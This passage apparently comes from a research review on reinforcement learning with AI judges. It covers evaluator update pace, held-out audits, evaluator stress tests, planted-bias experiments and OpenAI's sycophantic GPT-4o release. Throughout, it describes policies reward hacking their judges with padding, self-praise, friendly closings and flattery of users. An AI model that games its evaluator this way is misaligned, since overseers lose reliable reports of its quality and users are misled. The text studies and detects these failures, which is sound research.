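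Code has no single answer to match, since two correct programs can be written quite differently, so the exact comparison is not available and the bound no longer applies. Zhou instead had the judge sketch its own solution before scoring the policy's programs, and measured the judge–truth gap when the judge picked the best of 16. Sketching first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 with Qwen3-1.7B. Requiring the smaller model to write a complete program instead of a sketch increased the gap further, to 0.664.

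The smaller model solves only about 30% of these problems, so it was usually comparing programs with a faulty solution of its own. It had also written the programs, so a wrong program that followed the same mistaken approach as that solution would have looked right. The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, since the gap was 0.562 on the problems where the judge's solution was not cut off. For essays and other open-ended outputs, Zhou proposes that the judge commit to a rubric or tests in advance, but leaves this to future work.

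### Does a judge of the judge add evidence?

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have a model evaluate its verdicts. In meta-rewarding, which Lu and colleagues discuss as earlier work, a single model writes answers, judges them and judges its own judgements. They object that all the training data comes from the model itself. The extra step can catch an occasional slip in judging, but probably not an error that the model repeats in all three roles.

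*Meta Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses the added model to rewrite the judge's prompt during training. This could help when the judge can recognise a fault that its prompt doesn't mention. For example, the added model might insert an instruction to ignore self-praise. Rewriting the prompt would not help with a fault that neither model can recognise, and someone still has to establish that the new prompt is better than the old one.

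The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* added evidence because it learned from experts' scores of the verifier's analyses. These scores reflected whether the reported faults were real, which the experts' scores of the proofs did not cover. After training, the meta-verifier's verdicts added computation but no new information from experts.

The verifier could also learn to exploit the meta-verifier, which scores its analyses. When Shao and colleagues included the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting the proof scores. But the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the verifier may have stopped inventing faults, or it may have learned to describe invented faults more convincingly. Experts could determine which happened by scoring a new sample of analyses without seeing the meta-verifier's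 verdicts.

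## How fast should the evaluator change relative to the policy?

If the evaluator changes too slowly, the policy has time to exploit its errors. If it changes too fast, it learns mostly from the policy's latest outputs, which training makes steadily less varied. The best pace is between these extremes and depends on whether the evaluator's new labels come from outside the loop.

### A world with 4,096 possible outputs

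Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, varied how fast the judge changes relative to the policy in a world small enough to measure everything exactly. An output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. Each of the 4,096 possible outputs has a fixed true quality that the judge cannot see. The policy and the judge are small recurrent neural networks, and the judge's scores partly agree with true quality at the start. Sarr tracked the average true quality of the policy's outputs, their variety, and the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between its scores and true quality.

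In the baseline, the judge trained on the policy's outputs after every policy update, with no true labels. Across five random seeds, true quality rose in the first iteration and then barely changed. By the third iteration, the policy produced almost the same output every time. The judge's alignment fell, while the average score it gave the policy kept rising. One seed got stuck at a much lower quality than the others.

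Sarr then changed how the judge was updated:

| Judge | Final true quality | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Reset at intervals towards its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with a small outside correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
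| Continually corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

For the small correction, Sarr used true labels for a 5% sample drawn evenly from all possible outputs rather than from the policy. The last row uses the true quality of every output, which no real developer has, so it is an upper bound. It shows that the baseline stopped well short of what the policy could have learned.

Sarr's explanation is that a fast judge trains on a shrinking set of outputs. Its scores for everything else drift, and by then the policy has stopped exploring. When the judge updates a tenth as often, the policy can explore for longer while the scores still resemble true quality. A frozen judge doesn't drift, but the policy converges on whatever that judge overrated at the start.

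The frozen judge had much better alignment than the baseline judge but almost the same final quality. A correlation over 4,096 outputs barely depends on the top few, which are the ones the policy ends up producing.

Some of the slower judge's advantage may come from avoiding bad runs. Averaging several judges removed the bad seed without raising the level the other seeds reached, so the good baseline seeds probably reached about 1.75. Avoiding the bad seed would then account for about half of the slower judge's 0.32 gain over the baseline. Sarr also tried updating the judge every two, five and ten policy updates and reported only the best result. The slower judge made a tenth as many updates, so it may have had less time to drift. A run ten times as long would show whether slow updates prevent the decline or only delay it.

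This study, published on a personal website, used tiny networks, no language and an artificial measure of quality. It shows that the pace of updates can matter by itself, but the best ratio for a language model could be quite different from ten to one.

### How quickly does a judge go out of date?

A judge that changes slowly grades less well if the answers it has to grade keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on competition mathematics problems with known answers. They collected answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and from newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair held one correct and one wrong answer from the same model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

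The study fine-tuned three language models as judges, using three training methods. Judges trained on the older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones. Some of that drop could be because newer models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. Comparing judges on the same newer answers avoids this problem. On those answers, judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on older ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the gains were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

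Developers may not have to retrain a judge from scratch. With DPO, freshly trained judges beat out-of-date ones on the newer answers by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for the three models tested. Singh and colleagues then trained the out-of-date judges for one more pass on newer answers, which reduced the gaps to 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. For this pass, they used a DPO setting that keeps a judge closer to its starting point than in their other runs. A judge can therefore get most of the benefit of recent answers from an update that keeps it fairly close to its starting point. On the older answers, the updated judges did better than freshly trained ones for two of the three models and worse for the third.

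Most of the judges were also less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. Developers who move a policy to new prompts may therefore need labels for those prompts even if the policy has barely changed.

No model in this study had trained against the judges, so the study measures how judges age when no model has learned to exploit them. The labels came from known answers, so the study also doesn't show how much a judge gains from recent outputs when it has to label them itself.

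### Current outputs against old ones

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests the value of recent outputs with a policy that does train against the evaluator. A rubric generator reads a set of the policy's answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A frozen verifier checks each answer against them, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

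The generator earns two rewards. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion contributes

v(1 − v)

to the first reward. This is zero when every answer passes or every answer fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass. But swapping every "yes" with "no" would leave this reward unchanged and reverse the ranking, so it encourages criteria that separate answers without regard to which ones are better. The second reward supplies the direction. The verifier applies the same criteria to seven reference answers with a known ranking, and the generator earns more when the scores reproduce that ranking.

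The researchers first trained the generator on the starting policy's answers, then trained the policy against it. In the next round, they continued training one version of the generator on the starting policy's answers and another on the newly trained policy's answers. The version trained on the new policy's answers improved more, while further training on the old answers sometimes made the generator worse. The updated generator also improved the policy more than the previous generator did on all four open-ended benchmarks.

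This covers only one extra round. The generator had already trained on the starting policy's answers, so the new ones may have helped partly because they were unfamiliar. Answers of similar quality from an unrelated model would help separate the two explanations.

Writing criteria after seeing the answers also seems to help. On AlpacaEval 2, with another AI model as the judge, the method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 38.5% to 67.1%. A 235-billion-parameter generator that wrote its criteria from the prompt alone raised it to 58.5%.

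The reward based on known rankings added little accuracy. Across six preference benchmarks, the generator averaged 58.1% accuracy with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranking reward and 52.7% without the separation reward. The untrained generator averaged 37.8%. It scored 36.4% on one test with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%, so ties probably counted as errors, and part of the gain from training may come from breaking ties. The models must also have had some ability to judge quality before training, because the separation reward contains no information about quality.

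### A teacher that follows slowly

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, slowed the evaluator in a loop with no outside labels. In one version of their method, the policy trains on majority votes, but a separate teacher casts them. After each step, its weights become

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · policy.

If α were fixed at 0.99, for example, any one policy's influence on the teacher would halve about every 69 steps. Zhang and colleagues raise α during training, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and more slowly later.

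If the policy suddenly started answering "0" to every problem, rewards based on its own majority answer would reinforce the habit at once, while a slowly updated teacher would still favor the earlier answers. However, the delay adds no information about which answer is correct. If the policy's most common answer was wrong from the start, the teacher starts with the same wrong answer. If the policy drifts gradually, the teacher can drift with it.

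The researchers compared their method with three label-free rewards based on the model's certainty, the low entropy of its outputs, and agreement with the current policy's majority answer. In the training curves, the three baselines improved and then collapsed, while the new method stayed stable. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH dataset.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
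|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| Low entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Current policy's majority | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Slow teacher's majority | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Majority on a rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |

These scores don't show the collapse, presumably because they come from checkpoints before it happened. The closest comparison is between the slow teacher and the current policy's majority, since both rewards are votes. The slow teacher did better on three benchmarks and worse on AIME. Its lead on MATH500 was five problems out of 500. The slow teacher therefore helps mainly by letting training continue without collapsing, and less by raising the peak score.

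A slow evaluator may not be the only way to get this stability. In the version in the table's last row, the current policy answers each question in its original form and in a rephrased one, and the majority answer to one form grades the answers to the other. Training was also stable in this version, even though the votes have no delay. Both versions prevent the policy from raising its reward just by agreeing with itself on the same set of answers.

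### Updating when the scores stop separating answers

Developers can also use the scores to decide when to update the evaluator. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, a method in which one Qwen3-8B model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics. A smaller frozen model grades the answers.

They first examined EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between 50 steps of policy training and 50 steps of rubric training. Both methods use GRPO, which learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers to it get the same score. Under EvoLM's fixed schedule, this happened on 32% of test prompts at step 200 and on 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

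RACE replaces the fixed schedule with these rules:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. If their scores differ enough, the policy trains on them.
2. If the scores barely differ and the answers are also nearly alike, the system discards them. If the answers vary but the scores don't, the system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for rubric training.
3. When too many prompts have uniformly high scores, policy training pauses and rubric training begins. The threshold starts at 40% of prompts, as a running average.
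4. When the rubric reward stops improving, policy training resumes.

On eight benchmarks, RACE averaged 73.0 and EvoLM 71.3. Both used 500 policy updates, but RACE used 200 rubric updates to EvoLM's 500. When Chen and colleagues added the sorting in steps 1 and 2 to the 50-step schedule, the average was still 71.3, so the sorting alone doesn't explain the improvement.

RACE also adjusts its thresholds to steer policy phases towards 25 steps and rubric phases towards 12, so the trigger has less control over phase length than the rules suggest. Comparing RACE with a fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would show whether the trigger itself helps. Random phase lengths gave an average score of 71.4, which favours the trigger if those phases were about as long as RACE's. Targets of 10 and 5 steps also gave 71.4. These targets make switches more frequent while keeping the ratio of policy to rubric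 updates almost the same, so switching more often did not help.

No outside labels enter this loop. During rubric training, a new rubric's reward for a saved pair is

(new score of answer 1 − new score of answer 2) / max(old gap, 0.05),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Answer 1 is the one that the old rubric scored higher, and the old gap is the difference between the two old scores. Suppose the old rubric gave a wrong answer 0.82 and a correct one 0.80. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.80 earns the maximum reward of 1. A rubric that corrects the order, with 0.80 and 0.90, earns −1. This restores differences between scores, but it also exaggerates the old rubric's mistakes.

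The trigger also misses some exploitation. While padded answers are replacing concise ones, the two kinds get different scores and training appears to be working. Once nearly every answer is padded, the scores are uniformly high, just as they would be if the policy had mastered the prompts. During RACE's training, every answer scored 0.8 or above in 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, but no one can tell from the scores alone how many of those answers were good.

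RACE's rubrics did improve by one outside measure, scoring 49.2 on RewardBench 2 compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's. But a conventional reward model scored 86.4 on the same benchmark and produced the worst policy in the comparison, with an average of 63.5. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how an evaluator performs in training.

### Recent data with slow updates

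Evaluators trained on current outputs did better than those trained on old ones, and Sarr's judge did better when it changed less often. These results are compatible because the recency of the training data and the pace of updates are separate choices. When Sarr's slower judge updated, it still trained on the policy's current outputs. The continued training in the judge-ageing study likewise used newer answers while limiting how much the judge changed. Wolf and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the latest policy's answers but kept it fixed within each round.

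How fast the evaluator can safely change depends mainly on where its labels come from. Hong and colleagues updated their reward model at every step without a collapse, because a rule check and known answers supplied the labels. Sarr's best result also came from a judge that was continually corrected against the true quality. When the labels come from the training loop itself, each update can copy the policy's latest tendencies into the evaluator, and slower updates limit this. Fast updates can be unsafe even with good labels. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, the policy exploited a small network trained on correct labels for recent samples only. Keeping older labels, as Wolf and colleagues did when they pooled preference data, lets an evaluator learn from new outputs without depending on them alone.

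The pace may also need to change during a run. Zhang and colleagues made their teacher change more slowly as training went on, whereas RACE's policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half to 21.4 in the second, so rubric training started again sooner. The two methods respond to different failures. A voting teacher keeps giving rewards even when its answer is wrong, so it makes sense to limit how quickly a policy that may be drifting can change it. A rubric that every answer satisfies gives the policy nothing to learn from, and delaying the next round of rubric training will not fix that.

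Researchers could test this directly by running the same language-model loop four times, labeling either old or current outputs and making either small or large updates to the evaluator, with the same number of outside labels in each run. If current outputs with small updates worked best, repeating the four runs with the evaluator's own labels would show how much of that advantage depends on outside labels.

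## How can a shared blind spot be detected while training runs?

Developers can follow the average reward at every training step, but they can't tell from it alone whether the policy is improving or exploiting the evaluator, because it rises in both cases. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so its pass rate at accuracy a was 0.651 + 0.313a. If those acceptance rates had stayed fixed, the final pass rate of 0.938 would have meant an accuracy of 92%, but the actual accuracy was 20%.

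Growing agreement between the judge and the policy isn't evidence of progress either. If training solves the standard objective exactly, then for every output y to a given prompt

log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = r(y)/λ − constant.

The changes in the policy's probabilities then follow the judge's scores perfectly, as they would even if the scores were random. This agreement shows that the training algorithm worked, but not whether the scores were right.

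### A held-out audit

To find out whether the scores are right, developers have to compare the evaluator's verdicts with outside evidence that never enters training. A held-out audit could run as follows:

1. Before training, the developers set aside prompts for which they have known answers, tests or expert labels. The prompts should cover the same mix of tasks as the training prompts.
2. At every checkpoint, starting with the untrained policy, the policy answers all of these prompts under the same sampling settings.
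3. The current evaluator and a saved copy of the original one both grade the answers, without seeing the outside evidence.
4. The developers record accuracy, the pass rate, the false-positive rate and discrimination, which is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. They also record a measure of variety, such as the number of distinct answers per prompt.
5. Someone reads a random sample of the wrong answers that the evaluator accepted, since the rates can reveal an exploit but not what it consists of.

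| Change between checkpoints | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and pass rate rise, and discrimination holds | The policy is improving |
| Pass rate rises without accuracy, and the original evaluator also accepts more wrong answers | The policy is exploiting a blind spot that existed from the start |
| The current evaluator accepts more wrong answers, but the original one does not | Retraining has made the evaluator more lenient |
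| The evaluator accepts fewer correct answers | The evaluator has become too strict and may be driving correct answers out |
| Variety drops sharply and accuracy stalls | The policy has settled on a few outputs and may no longer sample better ones |
| The rates swing back and forth between rounds | The loop is cycling, perhaps because the evaluator forgets old labels |

A rising false-positive rate is ambiguous by itself, because it can also rise when an improving policy fixes its obvious errors first. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain obvious errors, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and another 20 contain subtle errors, which it accepts 80% of the time. The false-positive rate is 40%. If training fixes all the obvious errors, the rate doubles to 80%, although the number of accepted wrong answers falls from 24 to 16. Developers should therefore also track accepted wrong answers as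 a share of all answers, or compare only the questions that both checkpoints got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

Measuring discrimination can expose a failure that the false-positive rate understates. Llama's false-positive rate rose least among the judges that graded Zhou's policy, so it looked the most robust. But it also accepted fewer correct answers than before, and its discrimination fell from 0.27 to 0.08. Discrimination for the policy's own judge fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end both judges barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

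The audit of the untrained policy can serve as an early warning. Zhou multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers and reports that this score ranked the settings by how severe the problem was. The score was 0.51 for Qwen3-4B with short answers and 0.31 for a smaller model writing programs. This ranking is partly to be expected, since the score is nearly the same as the judge–truth gap before training. The score also can't predict how an individual run will turn out. The five Gemma runs all started with the same score, but only three inflated the pass rate.

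### How many answers the audit needs

To estimate a false-positive rate p with a 95% margin of error of m, developers need about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

wrong answers. At a rate of 0.65 and a margin of 0.05, that is 350. Only the policy's mistakes count towards this number, so a policy that is right 80% of the time has to answer about 1,750 prompts. At 95% accuracy, it has to answer 7,000. The audit becomes more expensive as the policy improves.

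Zhou's smaller audits used 128 questions, of which the policy got about 101 wrong. That gave a margin of error of about 9 points, so the audits could detect the jump from 65% to 89% but not a rise of 5 points. The full test set of 1,319 questions had a margin of about 3 points.

Detecting a change between two checkpoints takes more data, because both estimates are noisy. With separate prompts for each checkpoint, a margin of 0.05 on the difference requires about 700 wrong answers per checkpoint. Using the same prompts for both usually lowers that number, since hard questions tend to be hard at both checkpoints. Sampling several answers per prompt adds less information than sampling the same number of independent answers. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, four answers whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

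Errors in the outside evidence can be worse than noise because they can make an accurate judge look unreliable. Math-Verify, the program that Hong and colleagues used to check solutions, rejected 204 of 549 correct ones. If an audit used it as the reference for a policy that is right 80% of the time, about 60% of the answers it marked wrong would be correct. A perfect judge would accept all of those, so its measured false-positive rate would be about 60%. Checking a sample of the disagreements by hand would reveal the mistake.

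### How an audit wears out

An audit stops being independent once developers use it to make choices. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and developers test each one on a different set of 400 questions. The best checkpoint will score about 84% on average, by chance alone. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions makes the differences between them less noisy, but the winner will still tend to be a checkpoint that happens to suit those questions.

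Choosing checkpoints by audit score also favours policies that benefit from errors in the audit's labels. In the invented example with answers A, B and C, the labellers accept the round 4 policy's answers most often, although only 5% of them are correct. Developers who used the same labellers for the audit would therefore choose that policy.

Developers can reduce the first problem by keeping two labelled sets. They can use one to choose checkpoints and decide when to stop, as *DUET* does, and leave the other unused until they have made those decisions. If accuracy is clearly lower on the second set, the first is probably no longer reliable and needs new questions. A second set from the same labellers does not help with the second problem.

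An AI judge that has no part in the reward is not an adequate substitute for the outside evidence. In Zhou's panel runs, Qwen3-14B was such a judge, and it accepted more wrong answers as training went on. More generally, a signal can stop being informative once it becomes a training target, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025 with models' written reasoning. As of September 2026, OpenAI does not show that reasoning to its automated graders.

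### Scoring every policy with every evaluator

Developers who save their old policies and evaluators can use them to look for a shared blind spot without collecting new labels. The method comes from coevolution research, which has the same problem with relative scores. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano asked whether robots that evolve to chase and evade each other become steadily better. A predator's success against the current prey doesn't show this, because it can stay level while both improve, or rise because the prey got worse.

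In a test called a Master Tournament, the best robot of each generation competes against the best opponents of earlier generations. Continuous progress would appear as a curve that keeps rising. Floreano and Mattiussi's *Companion slides for the book Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* reports that real robots progressed only in the first 20 generations or so, after which the curves are flat or falling.

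For a language model, the rows of the table are saved policies and the columns are saved evaluators. The policies and the two judges below come from the invented example. The last column needs outside evidence, so the developers wouldn't normally have it.

| Policy | Pass rate, first judge | Pass rate, retrained judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| After round 1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
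| After round 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| After round 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

During training, the developers see the first judge's scores in round 1 and the retrained judge's scores afterwards. These scores barely change, going from 0.87 to 0.84 to 0.85. But the full table shows that the retrained judge rates the round 1 policy far below the untrained policy, so round 1 made the policy worse. Each column of the table compares policies scored by the same judge, while differences within a row come from the judges because the outputs are the same.

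The table can also show forgetting. If a new policy does badly under an old judge, either an old exploit has returned or the old judge was wrong about something, and a person can read the outputs to find out which. If the loop cycles, the table shows a checkerboard of high and low scores. Ten policies and ten judges make 100 combinations, but each policy has to write its answers only once.

However, both judges give the round 4 policy 0.85, and no other policy has a higher minimum score. The table cannot expose C because no saved evaluator rejects it. The robots' table had an advantage because each entry recorded whether the predator actually caught the prey, while each entry in the evaluators' table is only a judge's score. Adding one column of outside labels, even for a sample of each policy's outputs, would expose C if the labellers could see the flaw.

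### Tests that need no answer key

Developers can also test an evaluator by editing answers in ways whose effect on quality they already know. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes evaluator stress tests, which compare how much a score changes with an answer's form and with its content.

For example, a developer could make two edited copies of a sound answer. The first keeps every claim but adds headings and a confident closing line. The second keeps the layout but changes a number so that the conclusion no longer follows. If the first copy scores 0.10 higher than the original and the second scores 0.02 lower, the style changes affected the judge's score five times as much as the error did. During training, the developer could also rewrite the outputs of two checkpoints in the same plain style and score them again.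 If the newer checkpoint leads by 0.20 before the rewriting and by 0.03 after it, most of its apparent progress was in style, provided that the rewriting didn't change the content.

*RubricRobustness* applies a similar test to AI graders that check answers against long lists of expert-written criteria. It takes answers the grader has already scored and reverses statements, removes parts or adds off-topic text. A sound grader should lower the score each time. Added text may be the hardest change to penalize, because an answer that met a criterion before usually still meets it afterwards.

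These tests don't need an answer key because the damage is deliberate, but they cover only faults that someone thought to insert. They would miss the flaw in C if nobody recognised it as a flaw. If an answer is already wrong, reversing one of its statements may correct it. A judge that detects inserted errors may also miss the errors a policy has learned to make, which are often better disguised.

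### Planting a known bias

With a real judge, researchers rarely know when exploitation began, so they can't say whether a detector noticed it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the bias themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

clean judge's score + 0.5 · b,

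where b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the output and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, kindly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploitation to the step at which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring outputs. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The starting points ranged from step 68 to step 478.

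Exploits tended to start earlier when the exploited feature was already associated with good answers. Over the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on either dataset. Kindly closing phrases on HealthBench were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful outputs, and the policy started exploiting them after 68 steps. Six runs are a small sample, but they show that an exploit can still appear after hundreds of clean steps. Once the exploit began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs, so an audit every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition.

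The damage showed up on some benchmarks but not others. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where another AI model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit matched the judging model's preferences.

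They then gave several detectors the training logs, without the clean scores, and asked when the exploitation had started. Their own detector is an AI agent that compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, measures how common it is and narrows down when it started. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could also search the logs freely. The fixed monitors read three outputs, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

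| Detector | Runs in which it found an exploit | Total timing error over those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Specialised agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 |
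| Fixed monitor that also sees the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

Both fixed monitors missed all three exploits on HealthBench. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in many answers. Comparing checkpoints helped detection, but seeing the scores did not. The specialised agent cost only about five cents per run.

The agent sometimes found the right step but the wrong cause. With the larger Qwen model, it dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the behavior as a formatting template, so a developer who acted on that description would have fixed the wrong problem.

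The comparison couldn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained an exploit. The two settings in which no exploit emerged could have served as controls. The agent also worked from complete logs, including late outputs in which the exploit was obvious, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how soon it would detect an exploit during a live run. CHERRL also treats an AI judge's score as clean. The planted features are superficial and the clean judge isn't set up to reward them, so they are easier to find than an error that every judge shares.

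### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

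Before release, the model generally did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also a source for the reward. The trial could therefore share the reward's bias, and a policy that had learned to please raters would be expected to pass it.

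Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Their impressions were the evidence least connected to the reward, but OpenAI gave them less weight than the positive trial results, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. On Monday the company began returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days exposed many users to the problem.

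This was a single update rather than a loop of many rounds, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so the account can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a check separate from training can still fail because it measures what training rewarded.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Testers can check for some sycophancy with an answer key, by asking a factual question, disputing the correct answer and seeing whether the model gives in. No key exists for how far a model should validate someone's anger, so people need to judge those replies against a written standard rather than by whether they enjoyed them.
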